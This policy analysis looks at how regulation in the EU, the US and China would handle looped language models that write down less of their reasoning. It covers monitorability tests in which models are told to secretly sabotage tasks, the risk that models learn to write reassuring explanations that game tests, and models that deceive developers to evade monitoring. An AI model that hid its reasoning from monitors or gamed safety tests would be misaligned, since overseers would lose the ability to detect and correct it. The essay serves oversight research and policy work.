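The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of models with systemic risk to show that they meet their duties. It allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already fully assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training three sizes of Claude at once. If Anthropic shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has less to do for those two. Signatories also don't have to publish summaries for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

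The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets three main conditions for this comparison. The developer must not foresee materially different ways for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

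A looped version of an assessed model could meet the benchmark condition but fail the architecture condition. It might do no better on tests of hacking or biology but write down less of its reasoning, which would matter for loss of control, a risk that signatories must assess. Of the rules here, the architecture condition comes closest to covering looping. But the developer judges whether it is met, and could reasonably argue that a second pass changes little, since tests on small models have found only modest and uneven effects on monitoring.

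Signatories also agree to consider the computing resources available when people run the model, where they can foresee them. That seems to cover extra passes. The chapter lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure but doesn't require it. None of this applies to models below the systemic-risk threshold, which include Inkling 2 Mini and probably GLM-5.4.

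### American export controls and federal policy

US export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, but they exclude anything published without restrictions on further distribution. They therefore don't cover a published paper on looping or weights that anyone can download. Sending unpublished weights or designs abroad may be restricted, depending on whether the government controls that kind of item.

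In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release could have freed some closed models from control. It didn't cover descriptions of an architecture. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

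The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then took the opposite approach, letting developers decide whether to release models openly and telling agencies to support open models, for example by helping startups and academics get computing power. A June 2026 executive order created a process for developers to show frontier models to the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that it is voluntary.

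Chip controls are still the US government's strongest tool. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the Commerce Department announced an interim rule in November meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely through foreign data centres. The rule makes large training runs harder but does much less to prevent developers from converting existing models to new architectures. Adding a loop to GLM-5 would take about 700 H100 chips for a month, and Titus's looped Qwen model needs only one H100 to run.

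California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting those used for later modifications. Developers must report certain safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. This duty depends on what the model does, so a design that leaves less for a monitor to read wouldn't trigger it.

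### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the same day Inkling 2 Mini came out, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report followed a seven-month investigation and makes 12 recommendations. The chairs want to ban the models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. An existing order keeps DeepSeek's technology out of civilian agencies.

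The chairs have good evidence that these models are popular. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of the tokens that American customers requested went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren fairly calls the chairs' report "a bit handwavy" about specific dangers, since its warning that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models applies to American ones as well.

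In July the House Committee on Homeland Security said the investigation would examine the techniques used to train the models. But the recommended bans depend on where a model comes from. An American company could follow Z.ai's description, loop its own model and sell the result to the government, even if the loop made that model harder to oversee than the Chinese models the bans would cover.

Models with mixed origins would be harder to classify. Composer 2 would probably count as Chinese-developed, because the coding company Cursor built it on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. The status of the first Inkling is less clear, since Thinking Machines Lab designed and trained the model itself but used data from Kimi K2.5 in the final training phase.

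The chairs also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Uren supports a domestic alternative, which would probably reduce the use of Chinese models more than a ban would. It would also put more weights into circulation. If Congress funds the programme, the shared facilities would be a natural place to test new architectures before release.

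### Bills that name traits and techniques

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further than any current law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six "precursor" traits and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. These traits include the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

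The traits that Reason and the sponsors describe are all things a model can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, mentions neither architecture nor latent reasoning. But the bill could affect looped models indirectly, because the sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes systems that people can "easily" modify to reach human-level performance. Open weights are easier to modify than closed ones, and an extra loop is one possible modification.

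The ban on possession would change open release the most. If regulators later found a listed trait in a published model, everyone with a copy could be breaking the law. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

Landes says in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would also pause systems that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train until a new federal department had a review process. The mistake of leaving repeated layers out of the count would matter here too, because the penalties include prison sentences of up to 20 years.

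Representative Ro Khanna has announced a separate bill that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, it would also punish developers who disable logging or containment systems. Looping probably wouldn't count as disabling logging, because the logging system would still record all the text the model writes, even if it writes less. The auditors could be more useful, since they could check how deep a closed model is.

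Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court order against an open-weight model would come too late to retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

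Congress has considered one bill aimed directly at a technique, distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would let the government sanction Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly query American models and train their own on the answers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Distillation doesn't copy the queried model's architecture, so the bill wouldn't slow the spread of looping.

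All of these bills are unlikely to pass before January, when the current Congress ends and unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party hasn't settled how to handle AI and that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel. President Trump, who could veto any bill, has repeatedly rejected AI regulation.

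### China's policy on open release

China's government has encouraged open models. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council called for a thriving open-source ecosystem with international reach. The House chairs see this as an attempt to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, such as winning customers abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China.

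China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Some providers have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there, so a company that only uploads weights for download has far fewer duties than one that runs a chatbot.

In July 2026 Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. China also has a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission, and in 2020 it added some AI methods, including personalised recommendation. The government could add a model architecture to the list, but the restriction would be hard to enforce if the method had already been described in English on a public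 website.

If Beijing restricted the best Chinese weights, American companies would lose some cheap models. Their access to the techniques would depend on whether Chinese developers kept publishing reports.

### Testing monitorability before release

A government could require developers to show that overseers can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Testers might tell a model to secretly sabotage 100 tasks and require a monitor to detect at least 95 of the attempts. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts on average would pass by luck about 6% of the time. With 400 tasks and the same 95% standard, it would almost never pass.

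The result would hold only for the version tested, so testers should include several loop settings and at least one fine-tuned version. They also need to vary the tasks, because a developer could train its model to write reassuring explanations on a familiar test.

For a small model, writing realistic sabotage tasks would probably cost more than the computing. An exemption for models below 10²³ operations would spare most university projects. A looped model that can barely work as an agent can do little that a monitor would need to catch.

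In the United States, such a test would be easiest to defend in court for products that companies sell. If the government had to approve every upload, including a student's free model, the rule would look like a licence requirement for publishing, which American courts rarely allow. According to Outlook India, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that even a ban on freely available Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment.

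Foreign developers could ignore an American test, but the government can set conditions for what it buys. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security prefer rules for government suppliers and published findings about security risks. If federal contracts required monitorability results, Inkling and GLM models would face the same standard. An agency would learn more about a model's safety from those results than from knowing which country the model came from.

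### Limiting or disclosing unwritten computation

Redwood Research's proposed reports on architecture could start with three facts: how many layer applications each token goes through, whether users can change that number, and whether internal states pass from one token to the next. Anyone can check these facts against the code of an open-weight model, but a regulator would need an inspector inside the company or a whistleblower to check them for a closed model.

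Disclosure adds almost no work for researchers, because they normally publish these facts. American courts also tend to accept requirements that sellers state uncontroversial facts about their products. But publishing the reports could spread a technique that its developer had not disclosed. If OpenAI had to confirm how Astra works, competitors would learn more than they did from the press. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this, though outside researchers couldn't check them.

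A limit on depth is harder to design. It has to count ordinary layers as well as loops. A limit at Redwood Research's figure of 17,000 steps would forbid running Huginn with 64 passes but allow the far more capable GLM-5.4. Applying the limit only above a compute threshold would exempt Huginn, but also Inkling 2 Mini. Users could also exceed the limit after release by adding passes.

Developers that obeyed a strict limit would also lose any benefit from looping. The saving in SMELT's tests was modest, which suggests that they could bear this loss for now, even if Chinese competitors keep looping. A limit would be much harder to maintain if feedback between tokens, or some other deep design, turned out to bring several times the benefit.

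The First Amendment would also make it harder to limit publication of the code. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a US federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts haven't settled whether it equally protects weights, which nobody can read as text. A limit on what companies deploy would be easier to defend in court than a limit on what researchers write.

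### Agreements among developers

Large developers could agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable, for example by not passing internal states between tokens. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to detect improper distillation. That protects each company's own product, whereas an agreement on architecture would require each to give up an advantage that its rivals might secretly keep.

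The dispute over Astra's depth shows how hard such an agreement would be to verify. Auditors like those in Khanna's plan could check compliance without revealing designs to competitors.

Competition law also makes it difficult for developers to agree not to use an efficient method. The EU's treaty specifically prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development, and American antitrust law could also apply. Developers would need an exemption or clear advice from the authorities before making such a pact. A pact that covered only commercial products would not restrict university research, and a truly voluntary one would raise few free-speech problems. If a government threatened companies into joining, they could challenge the threat in court.

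A pact among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as Z.ai or Alibaba. Barnett and Abeyta's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous AI research. The plan relies on verification because the parties don't trust each other, and it includes ways to locate and monitor existing chips.

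Chip monitoring could reveal a large training run, but inspectors would have to look at the code to find out whether the model loops. A conversion like LT2's, which takes about two days on one chip, could easily escape notice. Controlling new architectures would depend mostly on the restrictions on research, which would be the hardest part to reconcile with academic freedom.

### Delaying publication

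Researchers could also wait, say, six months before publicly describing a new technique, and tell safety teams about it first. This would be pointless for looping, which has been public since 2018. For an unpublished method, it could give safety teams more time, at least until someone else discovered the method or a journalist found out.

A delay would harm research if it shut out independent groups like those that studied Huginn's and Ouro's internal states. Early access for selected researchers would preserve only some of that work.

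The US government would have great difficulty delaying publication. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later after a newspaper published similar information. It has more power over work it pays for or classifies. It can also order inventors to keep a patent application secret, though a company can avoid this by never applying for a patent.

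A delay would last only if other countries joined it. Boss Zhipin had described its looped model before Astra came out, so an American rule that kept OpenAI from discussing looping would have held back very little. In Europe, a developer that released open weights but delayed describing the architecture would also risk losing the open-source exemption.
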